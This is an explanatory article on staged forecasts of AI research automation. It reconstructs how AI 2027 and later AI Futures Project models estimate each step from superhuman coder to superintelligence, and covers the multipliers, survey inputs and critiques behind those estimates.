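# Justifying transition estimates in staged forecasts of automated AI research

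## What does a staged forecast of AI research automation claim?

A staged forecast of AI research automation is a step-by-step prediction of how AI might take over the work of the people who develop it. The forecaster names several levels of ability between today's systems and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. One level might be an AI that can do all of a company's coding, and a later level might be an AI that can do all of its research. The forecaster then estimates how likely each step is and how long it would take.

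The best-known staged forecast underlies *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a narrative scenario from the AI Futures Project, a small AI forecasting group. The group has revised its numbers several times since. Its latest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026), forecasts that AI able to replace all human AI researchers will arrive during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much.

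### How AI software gets better

AI progress has two sources. Developers can use more computing power, or "compute", and they can improve the software, meaning the algorithms and data that turn computing power into a capable system. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, combines the two in a single quantity:

effective compute = software × physical compute

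If one arithmetic operation with 2025 software achieves as much as ten with 2020 software, the newer software has multiplied effective compute by ten without any additional chips.

Software improves through a loop. Researchers think of a change to the way a model learns, engineers write the code for it, and the team tests it on a small model. Changes that pass go into the next large training run. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, outlines a typical month at a leading company, in which most of the computing power goes to the large run. Several teams share the rest, and each completes about one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to find bugs.

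Kokotajlo and Lifland sort this work into implementing experiments (coding, running and monitoring them) and selecting experiments (having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results). The group later called these coding and research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to master coding first, because coding data are plentiful and it is easier to check whether a program works than whether an experiment was worth running.

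An AI that takes over part of the loop speeds it up, and since the loop produces a better AI, the next round may go faster still. These forecasts depend on that feedback, but it has limits. Suppose coding takes half of a project's time, and waiting for experiments and thinking about them takes the other half. An AI that writes code instantly would only double the pace. Research also has diminishing returns, because people find the easy improvements early and each later gain takes more effort. Whether progress accelerates or peters out depends on how those returns compare with the growth in research effort.

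Forecasters focus on software because a better algorithm can go into use almost at once, whereas a better chip has to be manufactured first. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore assume no growth in training compute after the first milestone, and ask how far software alone could go. Their group, the AI Futures Project, relaxed this assumption in its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), which includes growing computing power. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added the time a company needs to train a model with its new algorithms, which made the very fastest outcomes less likely.

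### The milestones

Six milestones recur in the group's work. Below, the requirement for the superhuman coder comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland, and the other five requirements come from the December 2025 model.

| Milestone | Plain meaning | Exact requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Does the best company engineer's coding, much faster and in many copies | On 5% of the company's compute, runs 30 agents for every human researcher, each finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the top coder |
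| Automated coder (AC) | Replaces the entire coding staff | On 5% of compute and with no human coders, keeps the project moving as fast as human coders without AI would |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Does all AI research, so that human researchers are no longer needed | On 1% of compute, matches the research taste of a staff whose every member equals the company's best researcher; also qualifies as an AC |
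| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Far surpasses the best human researcher | Exceeds the company's best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
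| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Far surpasses the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Does those jobs at a level above the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional |

The December 2025 model measures "twice the gap" in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread in a population. If a company's best researcher is three standard deviations above its median researcher, a SIAR is six above the best, or nine above the median. No real staff includes such a person, so the definition relies on a hypothetical, unlimited number of researchers drawn from the process that produced the actual ones. The last two milestones are defined less precisely, and the AI Futures Project calls its model's translation from research ability into general ability very rough.

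SC is a more demanding milestone than AC, though readers often treat them as the same. In AXRP's podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained the difference by supposing that a company could swap its AI coders for human coders who use no AI. A company with an AC would be indifferent between the AI and its present staff, while a company with an SC would be indifferent only if it were offered 30 copies of every staff member, each working 30 times faster, which is 900 times as much coding labour. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes a company as having an AC when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

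Dates for SC and AC therefore cannot be compared directly. In April 2025 Lifland gave SC even odds of arriving by 2030, and in August 2026 he gave AC even odds of arriving by January 2030. SC lies beyond AC, so without an estimate of the distance between them we cannot tell from these dates whether his view moved, or which way. The definition of SAR has changed too. The 2025 version also had to work 30 times faster than the best researcher and in 30 times the numbers, while the later one only has to match the productivity of a staff of such people. The SAR that the group now expects in 2027 is easier to reach than the one in *AI 2027*.

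### What an estimate for one step contains

A transition estimate can cover whether the step happens, how long it takes, and how fast research runs in the meantime. People often conflate these, though a forecaster can be confident of one and unsure of another.

The steps at the upper end of the chain may not happen. In the December 2025 simulations, some runs go from SAR to ASI within months. In others, the acceleration fades and the company gets no further until it has more computing power.

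A staged forecast measures the pace of research with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. If a company would need five weeks without AI to make the progress it now makes in one, the multiplier is 5. The multiplier covers the whole research loop, while coding uplift, which can be far larger, is the speed-up that engineers get on coding work alone.

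To estimate how long a step will take, Kokotajlo and Lifland start with its human-only time, which is how long it would take if humans did all the research with a fixed stock of chips. They divide this by the multiplier to get calendar time. With Lifland's illustrative figures from the podcast, a step of three human-only years takes three-fifths of a year at five times the speed. In the actual calculation, the AI improves during the step, so a simulation gradually raises the multiplier from its value at one milestone to its value at the next. The calendar time depends on the human-only time as well as the multiplier, so a step that would take unaided humans a century still takes four years at 25 times the speed.

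### Reading the numbers

Every figure for a later step is a conditional probability, the chance of one thing given another. Suppose AI automates coding by the end of 2028 in 40 of 100 possible futures, and in ten of those 40 it automates all research within another year. The chance of the second step given the first is 10 in 40, or 25%, while the chance of both is only 10%. Kokotajlo and Lifland's April 2025 forecast is conditional in this way. It assumes that an SC exists in March 2027 and does not estimate how likely that is. Forecasts can also depend on broader conditions. Since August 2026 the group has forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that earlier posts left unclear whether the dates allowed for government intervention and other deliberate delays.

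The median is the date or duration with even odds on either side. An 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, so a well-calibrated forecaster's intervals should contain the true value four times in five. Lifland's August 2026 forecast for AC had its 10th percentile in June 2027, its median in January 2030 and its 90th percentile in October 2070. That interval extends two and a half years before the median and more than 40 years after it. Kokotajlo's interval was much narrower, from January 2027 to April 2030 around a median of November 2027. Quoting only the medians would show that the forecasts differ by about two years but hide that Lifland takes a delay of decades seriously.

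Lopsided estimates like these often take the form of a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve. This shape suits a quantity that a forecaster knows only to within some factor, because the uncertainty multiplies or divides the estimate instead of adding to it or subtracting from it. For example, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that one of the ways in which research automation might follow coding automation would take two human-only years, with an 80% interval of one to four. Half as long and twice as long are equally plausible, and the duration can't fall below zero.

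Forecasters use Monte Carlo simulation when several uncertain quantities interact. A computer draws a random value for each quantity from its distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The spread of results is the forecast. Suppose a simulation makes only three draws for a single step. Two human-only years at four times the speed gives half a year, four years at twice the speed gives two years, and nine years at three times the speed gives three years. The median result is two years. Using the median of each input instead (four years and a threefold speed-up) gives one year and four months. Published forecasts report both kinds of figure, and neither is a mistake.

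### Named milestones or a share of tasks

The most detailed models before *AI 2027* used different stages. Davidson asks how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automating the tasks would be profitable and that an organisation could do it within a year if it tried. Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A threshold of 5% might reflect a single success such as self-driving vehicles, and by 50% the transformation might already be well under way.

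The calculation divides the "effective FLOP gap" by the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run. The gap is how much more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do all the tasks than one that can do a fifth of them. (A FLOP is one arithmetical operation.) Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, though anything from one to eight orders of magnitude seems plausible to him. The growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of software quality, computing power per dollar, and dollars spent. With human effort alone, it averages about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing the gap would take about eight years.

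Davidson then replaces this sketch with a full economic model. With best-guess inputs, modelling the bottlenecks on human investment more carefully lengthens the transition to about 12 years, and letting AI help with research and raise economic output shortens it to about five. Across the Monte Carlo runs, the median falls to about three years, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years. It falls partly because the runs exclude impossible combinations of inputs. If AI that can do everything turns out to be easy to train, the gap on the way to it cannot be large.

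Epoch AI (2025), in *GATE*, builds a similar idea into a model of the whole economy. Investment buys effective compute, effective compute automates labour tasks, automation raises output, and part of the output goes back into AI. The tasks here are those of the economy at large and not of AI research in particular. Three numbers fix the link from compute to automation: the share of tasks already automated (f₀), the effective compute at which AI can do everything (T), and the size of the FLOP gap in orders of magnitude (g). Below T/10^g the share stays at f₀. Above that threshold it climbs in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, C:

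f(C) = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × [log C − log(T/10^g)] / g, with logarithms to base 10

Suppose that 10% of tasks are automated at the start, that full automation needs 10^30 operations, and that the gap is four orders of magnitude. The share of tasks AI can do stays at 10% until 10^26 operations, then rises to 55% at 10^28, halfway up the logarithmic scale, and 100% at 10^30. With a wider gap, the share starts rising earlier and rises more gradually.

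A task share is continuous and can be used directly in standard economic models of growth. Its weakness is that it ranks all tasks on a single scale from easy to hard. *GATE* does not distinguish manual from cognitive work and leaves out new kinds of task that may appear, and Davidson acknowledges that the percentage would be hard to measure. A task share also stops at 100%, where the upper half of the milestone chain begins. Davidson separately guesses that getting from there to superintelligence would take less than a year, reasoning that full automation would multiply research effort more than tenfold.

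Named milestones make it clearer which skill is missing at each stage. Between AC and SAR, that skill is research taste, so someone who thinks taste will come slowly can dispute only that step. But every milestone needs a threshold, and people disagree about where the thresholds lie. The two approaches have begun to merge. In the AI Futures Project's current model, the same formulas apply throughout, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve, and AC and SAR are labels for points on a continuous path.

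### One path and many

A scenario such as *AI 2027* tells a single month-by-month story, in this case one in which a fictional company reaches SC in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe it as one of many possible futures. The forecasts behind it are distributions. The group's modal year, the single year they thought most likely, was 2027, but their medians were later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the medians at publication for artificial general intelligence, in the sense of TED-AI, as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland.

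A forecast's most likely year can be earlier than its median year. If 2027 has a probability of 20%, 2028 has 15%, and each of the next few years has 10%, then 2027 is the most likely year, but the cumulative probability does not pass 50% until 2030. Several newspapers missed this distinction in early 2026. They compared the old modal year with the new model's output for median inputs, which made the authors' change of mind look larger than it was.

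A model's makers may also disagree with its output. In December 2025, the model gave a median of late 2030 for AC under Lifland's own settings, but his all-things-considered forecast was mid-2032. He chose the later date mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and for training data shortages, which the model leaves out.

The scenario's dates also differed from Kokotajlo's median by the time it was published. They were close when the team began writing in early 2024, but his median then moved later. The team mostly left the plot where it was because moving it back a year or two would have been a great deal of work. On AXRP, Lifland described a subtler problem with telling a forecast as a story. If a drastic event has a 3% chance each month, a writer who always picks the most likely course for the next month will never include it, even though the chance that it happens at least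 once in three years is about two in three.

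## How did AI 2027 put a number on each transition?

The forecast behind the scenario assumes that the superhuman coder (SC) arrives in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median dates for the later stages are July 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), November 2027 for a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and April 2028 for artificial superintelligence (ASI). The 80% intervals widen with each stage. They run from March 2027 to March 2028 for SAR, from May 2027 to 2034 for SIAR, and from June 2027 to some time after 2100 for ASI.

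Each step has two inputs: its human-only time, and the progress multipliers at its start and end.

| Step | Human-only time, median (80% interval) | Multiplier, start to end | Calendar time by the formula below | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a separate 15% chance of no gap | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
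| SIAR to ASI | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

Kokotajlo chose some of these inputs and Lifland others, because they had no time to estimate each one independently. They describe the result as closer to Kokotajlo's view than to Lifland's, though both found the overall distributions plausible.

### Converting human-only time into calendar time

The human-only times assume a fixed number of researchers, a fixed stock of chips, and no training run bigger than the one that produced the SC. The multiplier compares the company's actual pace with the pace it would manage without any AI newer than 2024. The comparison assumes a standard, projected human workforce, because otherwise a company could raise its multiplier by laying off researchers without improving its AI.

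Dividing the human-only time by the AI speedup works only if both refer to the same stage of research. Improvements get harder to find over time, so an AI that does research ten times as fast as humans will not make software improve ten times as fast as it did years earlier. On AXRP, Lifland explained that the division is valid because the humans and the AI face the same remaining problems, and the human-only time already accounts for how hard those problems are.

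The multiplier also changes during a step. Let H be the human-only time, and let a and b be the multipliers at the start and end. If the multiplier grows exponentially with the share of the gap crossed, then it equals a × (b/a)^x once the company has crossed a share x. A small slice of the gap, dx, takes H × dx divided by that multiplier. Adding up all the slices gives the calendar time:

T = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

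For SC to SAR, this gives 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5, or 0.40 years. The transition would take 0.8 years with a constant multiplier of 5 and 0.16 years with a constant multiplier of 25. The result is closer to 0.16 than to 0.8, even though the company spends about 70% of the time on the first half of the gap, while its AI is still relatively weak.

Kokotajlo and Lifland ran a simulation and describe the rise in the multiplier only as exponential, so the formula is a reconstruction. It matches their medians for the two later steps. For SC to SAR it gives a slightly longer time than theirs, because it leaves out the 15% chance that the first SC is already a SAR. With that chance included, 15 of every 100 simulated futures have no gap, so the median future is the 35th shortest of the 85 that have one. Its human-only time is about 3.4 years, which converts to 0.34 years, or the published 0.3 after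 rounding. The same calculation gives a 90th percentile of about 0.95 years, which also matches the published figure.

The forecast's text gives the 80% interval for SAR to SIAR as 0.04 to 56 years, but the 56 is probably a misprint for 5.6. The upper end of the human-only interval, 380 years, converts to about six calendar years, and the forecast's summary gives 2034 as the late date for SIAR.

From the first step to the last, the human-only time grows about 24-fold, from 4 years to 95, but the calendar time shrinks because the multiplier at the start of the step grows 50-fold. The forecast of an accelerating takeoff depends on the multipliers growing faster than the human-only times. Yet the simulation used a single value for each multiplier, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list among the forecast's limitations. The published intervals therefore reflect uncertainty about the human-only times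 but not about the multipliers.

### The gap from coding to research

For the first transition, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered what a superhuman coder might still lack. They gave each possibility a weight and a duration, then approximated the mixture with a single lognormal distribution.

| What the company still needs | Weight | Human-only time (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | 0 years |
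| New training environments that cost no more compute than the SC's | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
| New training environments that cost more compute | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |
| A scientific advance, and not just more engineering | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |

The argument for a zero gap starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for humans are often easy for machines, and the reverse. People have therefore been poor at guessing which skills AI will acquire last. Kokotajlo and Lifland add two stories in which research skill arrives along with coding skill. In one, an AI trained to code generalises to research. In the other, great engineers and great scientists plan and notice mistakes in much the same way and differ mainly in what they know. Both stories are conjecture. The paradox is an observation about real machines, but it supports only the claim that the order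 in which AI will acquire skills is hard to predict, which gives no reason to choose 15% over 5% or 30%.

A training environment is a set of tasks on which an AI practises and receives a score. To teach research, a company might have the AI manage a team of SCs, reproduce published papers, or predict the result of an experiment before running it. It might also ask an AI whose training data ended six months ago to predict the breakthroughs made since. Such tasks are hard to score reliably because the right answer is often hard to know. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that some coding tasks have the same problem. Nobody has an answer key for secure, clean code that does what the scientist in charge intended, yet a company with an SC must have found a way to teach it. They suggest that the same method might work for research "with a bit of extra tinkering", but allow that the analogy between coding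 and research may fail.

If the environments take little compute to run, the delay is the time needed to design, build and test them, which Kokotajlo and Lifland guess would take human engineers one to four years. Environments that need more compute might involve large teams of AI agents working for simulated years on big projects. The company has no new chips, so in that case it must wait until better algorithms reduce the compute needed.

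The scientific obstacle might be learning from little data, which a researcher needs more than an engineer does, or learning where nobody can easily check the answer. Here the forecast cites its only dated precedent, the progress of game-playing AI from AlphaGo, which mastered Go, to EfficientZero, which learns games from far less experience. Kokotajlo and Lifland say this took about a decade, though only about six years separate the two systems. They infer that a comparable barrier would hold for years but not decades. The example is evidence that researchers can overcome a barrier of this kind, but it is a single success and doesn't show how many barriers have lasted longer. Researchers in those years also had growing supplies of chips and colleagues, both of which the human-only scenario rules out.

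Because the two slowest cases have the same duration, how the forecaster divides the 60% between them doesn't affect the estimate. Only the weights on the two quicker cases do, and by less than one might expect. Someone who rejected both quick cases would have a median of about five human-only years, which the multipliers reduce to half a calendar year.

### The gaps above human ability

There is no precedent for an AI that far exceeds the best researchers, so Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the gap from SAR to SIAR by scaling up a gap within the human range, the one between an AI that matches the company's median researcher and a SAR. The gap from SAR to SIAR is, by definition, twice as large.

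AI 2027 measures this distance in ratios. If each doubling of the total research effort so far multiplies the value of the AI's labour by the same factor, then two equal improvements in skill require the same number of doublings. The second takes much more work because the total to be doubled has grown.

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the field will have accumulated ten years of research, measured at the 2025 rate, when AI matches the median researcher. They estimate that humans would need another five years to reach a SAR. This brings the total to 15, which is 1.5 times the starting figure. A SIAR is two such improvements further on, so the total must grow by 1.5 twice more:

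15 × 1.5² − 15 = 18.75, or about 19 years

The forecast's 19 years is based on a starting figure of ten and a second figure of five years. The ten is a quick estimate based on the research done before 2025 and the time remaining until early 2027. The five years come from the four-year estimate for going from a superhuman coder (SC) to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), plus up to three years for the gap between an AI that matches the median researcher and an SC.

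The allowance of up to three years looks too large. Kokotajlo and Lifland convert zero to three calendar months into zero to three human-only years, citing the SC's multiplier of 5, but three months at five times the speed is only 15 months of human work. In the same derivation, they also cite a 90th percentile of 20 years for SC to SAR, whereas the forecast's main table has 10. Neither discrepancy changes the median much, but they suggest that the five years was chosen by judgement rather than by calculation.

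The next gap is very sensitive to the five-year estimate, which Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years. An estimate of one year would make the gap 2.3 years, ten years would make it 60, and 25 years would make it about 390. The starting total matters less. Halving it to five raises the gap from 19 years to 30, and doubling it to 20 lowers the gap to 14. The derivation also implies high returns to research, with the value of AI labour doubling about four times for each doubling of effort, roughly twice Davidson's 2022 estimate.

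The estimate of 95 years from SIAR to ASI extends the same method. A SIAR only has to be far better at AI research than anyone at one company, while an ASI must outdo everyone at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that surpassing the whole field of AI research by the required margin takes a bit less than another jump the size of the one from SAR to SIAR. They guess that extending this ability to all other cognitive work takes about half a jump more, because much of the skill should carry over. The total is 1.25 jumps, which they raise to 1.5 to allow for changes in the returns to research.

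Putting the medians into the formula gives about 80 years. The simulation gives 95 because it draws every input from a wide distribution. The number of jumps has an 80% interval of 0.3 to 7.5. With 7.5 jumps and the other inputs at their medians, the step would take humans almost 15,000 years. Adding the uncertainty about the earlier gaps produces the upper limit of a million years. The authors consider this limit probably too high, though they point out that progress could slow dramatically before ASI if nobody added computing power.

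On AXRP, Lifland called the human-only years the biggest weakness of the method, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. A researcher can at least imagine working with less computing power or with better colleagues, but no one has experience of improving on a SIAR without AI help.

### How much a superhuman coder speeds up research

Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder (SC) makes the coding part of research about 100 times faster. Experiments still take as long to run, so the company soon has more code than its chips can run. Most of the remaining gain comes from using the chips better, and the authors guess a range for the gain from each way of doing so.

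The largest gain, of 1.5 to 3 times, comes from concentrating on the best projects. Suppose that a team normally has a fifth of the company's chips. Giving it all of them might make it only 50% faster, since the chips would be mostly idle while the team wrote code. With near-instant coding, the team could run one experiment after another and work about five times faster, so it would make sense to give all the chips to the most valuable project for a while.

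Researchers could also redesign experiments to run at a smaller scale (a factor of 1.2 to 2). They could waste less compute by finding bugs in advance and stopping runs as soon as the result is clear (another factor of 1.2 to 2). At many companies, even medium-sized experiments run overnight with nobody watching. More elaborate experiments that test several variables at once might add a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. However, copies of one AI share the same blind spots, which multiplies the total by 0.8 to 1.

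Multiplying these together gives 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the estimate to 5. The calculation ignores any help an SC might give in choosing experiments, and counting that help would justify a higher figure. But when they extended the method to a SAR, the multiplier was too high for them to believe, so they suspected the method overestimated here too. None of the ranges comes from a measurement, and they call the final figure "just a guess".

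### Three estimates for a superhuman AI researcher

With a SAR, the company no longer has to wait for people to decide what to try. Kokotajlo and Lifland picture the equivalent of 50,000 AI agents, each working 30 times faster than the best human researcher, on 5% of the company's compute. They estimated the resulting multiplier by listing separate gains, chaining poll answers, and adjusting interview answers.

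The list of gains starts from the SC's multiplier of 5 and multiplies it by seven other factors. The two largest are both improvements in research taste, one from having many more researchers (2 to 8 times) and one from having better researchers (1.5 to 5 times). The product is 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900. Kokotajlo and Lifland set this estimate aside because it "feels too high" and because the poll and interview estimates were close to each other, at 26 and 24. They settled on 25.

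Both of those estimates rely on small, informal samples.

| Respondents | Question | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| 185 people in a Twitter poll | How much faster would your research go with ten times the compute? | In the upper part of the range from 1.2 to 2 times |
| 6 AI safety researchers in a Slack poll | How fast would it go with a tenth of the compute? | 0.6 times the present speed |
| 8 current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | How much faster would research go if all your colleagues matched the company's best and not its median? | 6.25 times |
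| 5 current or former staff of leading AI companies, in interviews | How fast would AI progress with 30 copies of every employee, each 30 times faster? | About 5 times |

The poll estimate starts from a scenario in which every researcher works 30 times faster on the same chips, so each has only a thirtieth as much compute per hour of thought. Only the six Slack respondents gave answers that bear directly on how much losing compute slows research. Their median answer was that a tenfold cut would leave research at 60% of its speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, reasoning that researchers at leading companies depend more on large experiments than safety researchers do.

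AI 2027 extended its 40% figure from a tenfold cut to a thirtyfold one with the formula 0.4^(log 30 / log 10). It reports the result as 22%, though the formula gives 26%. Thirty times 22% is about 7, and the corrected figure would give about 8. Lowering the respondents' median from 60% to 40%, an adjustment made without data, has a much larger effect. It halves this part of the estimate, from a factor of 14 to 7. To account for AI's ability to work without sleep, Lifland would have raised the 7 to about 10, while Kokotajlo preferred to leave it alone.

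Kokotajlo and Lifland next assign a factor of 3 to having 30 times as many researchers, after brainstorming what the extra labour could do. Raising everyone to the level of the best adds a factor of 2.5, the square root of the 6.25 from the third poll, because they assume a real staff is already halfway, in ratio terms, between all median and all best. The poll's respondents were friends of Kokotajlo and Lifland, and the two had guessed 4 before seeing the answers. Finally, a loss of diversity among near-identical AIs roughly halves the product. The result is 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139.

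The interview estimate draws on interviews from March 2024, which appear in *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The interview question assumed that computing power would keep growing at its recent rate. The takeoff forecast does not make this assumption. Most interviewees named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint.

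Their answers varied widely, and some depended on the length of the period. One interviewee expected three years of ordinary progress to take two years, and 30 years' worth to take ten. Another expected the first three years of progress to come ten times faster, but ten years' worth to come only about three times faster. The highest answer was 60 years of progress in three. Forethought found the five people through its authors' professional networks and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

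Kokotajlo and Lifland summarized these answers as a lognormal distribution with a median of 5. They doubled it because the question covered all AI progress, and they attribute about half of that to growing compute, which automated researchers would not directly speed up. They then multiplied by the same 2.5 as before, because the interviewees had imagined copies of ordinary colleagues, whereas a SAR matches the best ones. This gives 24, with a 90% interval of 5 to 112.

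The agreement between 24 and 26 supports the estimates less than it seems to, because both include the factor of 2.5 from the same eight people. Without that factor both would be about 10, so they would still agree, but their agreement is not evidence that the factor is right. If its true value were 1.25, the low end of the authors' range, the estimates would drop to 12 and 13.

The two calculations also treat diversity differently. The interviewees imagined copies of every employee, which would preserve the variety of a human staff, whereas SARs would mostly be copies of one another. Kokotajlo and Lifland cut the poll estimate by about half to account for this, but they don't adjust the interview estimate. With the same deduction, the interview estimate would be about 12.

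The interviews also provide a rough check on listing gains and multiplying them. Forethought asked about the effects of eliminating bugs, designing better experiments, running them at smaller scale, and allocating resources better. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied each person's answers together, and the products averaged about 14, while the same people's direct answers averaged about 5. If multiplying the gains listed for an SC overstates its multiplier by the same proportion, the multiplier would be about 2, and the step from SC to SAR would take almost nine months instead of the five the formula now gives.

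The individual answers make that correction less certain. One interviewee's separate gains multiply to about 1.9, well within the range of their direct answers. Another's multiply to about 1.5, far below the three- to tenfold acceleration they expected overall. Much of the excess comes from a single person, whose gains multiply to at least 400, compared with a direct answer of 20. Forethought also explains that most of these figures apply only to the experimental part of a project, so their product doesn't estimate the acceleration of research as a whole.

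The choice of 25 for the SAR multiplier matters a lot. The poll estimate's interval for that multiplier runs from 8 to 139. If the SC multiplier stays at 5 and the SIAR and ASI multipliers keep their proportion to the SAR's, the formula gives about two years from SC to ASI at the low end and less than four months at the high end. The published intervals leave out all of this variation.

Outside forecasters disagreed even about a much smaller speed-up. In a survey by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, experts thought that progress would more likely than not become three times faster once a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, were much more sceptical. By comparison, a software multiplier of 25 would make overall progress about 12 times faster under the halving rule that Kokotajlo and Lifland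 applied to the interviews.

### Multipliers beyond the human range

The SIAR's multiplier is also based on answers from the eight respondents from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median estimate was that a staff made up entirely of the best researchers would have a 3.25-fold advantage over one made up entirely of median researchers, counting only the choice and interpretation of experiments and not engineering. A SIAR is two such gaps above a SAR, so AI 2027 squares 3.25 to get about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 for a SAR to 250 for a SIAR.

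For ASI, Kokotajlo and Lifland used their estimate that it was 1.25 jumps further away. If each jump multiplies the pace of progress by 10, 1.25 jumps would multiply it by about 18. They reduced this to 8 because they expected diminishing returns, which brought the total multiplier to 2,000.

These figures assume that research taste keeps improving at a similar rate well above the best human. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the differences among researchers seem large right up to the top, as does the pay of the most sought-after people. If human ability were close to a natural ceiling, the best researchers would probably be bunched together. They also suggest that the unseen part of the range of ability is about as large as the part we can see, by analogy with Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. They speculate that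 a search of a thousand or a million Earths might find a human with ten times the research taste of today's best.

The survey and the salaries are evidence about differences between people, and extending them beyond people relies on the analogy. The authors compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea, finds that it gets too deep to walk, and wonders how deep it is miles from shore. An error here would have a limited effect on the date of the SAR but a large effect on everything after it. If a SIAR's multiplier were 50 instead of 250, the formula would give about 0.55 years for SAR to SIAR, and cutting ASI's multiplier by the same factor would lengthen the last step from two months to almost ten.

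### The dispute over bottlenecks

One objection to the high multipliers is based on Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that don't get faster limit the speed of the whole. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this objection treats research as a fixed list of tasks. Even if running experiments took half of researchers' time and got no faster, an AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the pace of research, because the company would learn more from each one.

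The critique *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* questions whether better-chosen experiments could produce multipliers in the hundreds or thousands. AI development also includes cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, and better-chosen experiments do not make up for delays in all of these. A 2,000-fold speed-up is possible only if almost none of the work resists automation.

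In the discussion below the critique, a commenter pointed out that the milestones already deal with much of the objection. A SAR does the whole job of the best human researcher, 30 times faster. If AI is still poor at some essential part of the job, the company does not yet have a SAR. The difficult task therefore lengthens the human-only time before the milestone rather than reducing the multiplier after it. The critic conceded that the objection had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. Computing power can still limit a SAR, because faster thinking does not speed up the chips that run its experiments. However, the commenter thought that much better research taste and flawless execution could make a fixed supply of chips over 100 times more useful. The commenter considered this extrapolation reasonable because the gains from better taste show no sign of slowing within the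 human range.

The critique's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that most of the guesses in the forecast depend on one another in sequence, so confidence in the final date should be much lower than in any single guess. Only the SAR's multiplier is supported by more than one estimate. Each human-only time was derived in only one way, and the 19-year and 95-year figures each build on the guess for the previous gap.

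Errors in the two kinds of input can also offset each other. The same commenter thought the multipliers were too high and the human-only times somewhat too long, and on balance expected a somewhat slower takeoff than the one published, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

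## What supports an estimate of when coding will be automated?

The takeoff dates depend on a separate estimate of when AI will automate coding. For this step, unlike the later ones, forecasters can measure existing AI systems and extend the trend. The AI Futures Project has extrapolated three quantities: the length of the tasks AI can complete, the speed-up it gives to engineers, and the revenue of the leading AI company. Each method needs a present value, a growth rate, and a guess at the value when a company first has an automated coder (AC). If the quantity doubles at regular intervals, then

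time to AC = doubling time × log₂(value at AC / present value)

Nobody can measure the value at AC in advance, and the three methods differ mainly in how much that matters.

### How METR measures time horizons

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 because ordinary benchmarks do not provide a long trend to extend. Models soon score close to the maximum on any given benchmark, and scores on its replacement are not comparable with the old ones. Human working time puts easy and hard tasks on the same scale.

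METR combined several sets of tasks, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. The easiest set has 66 single steps that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds. The hardest, RE-Bench, has research engineering problems on which most experts make progress given eight hours. METR timed people on the tasks, ran each AI model on them, and fitted a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

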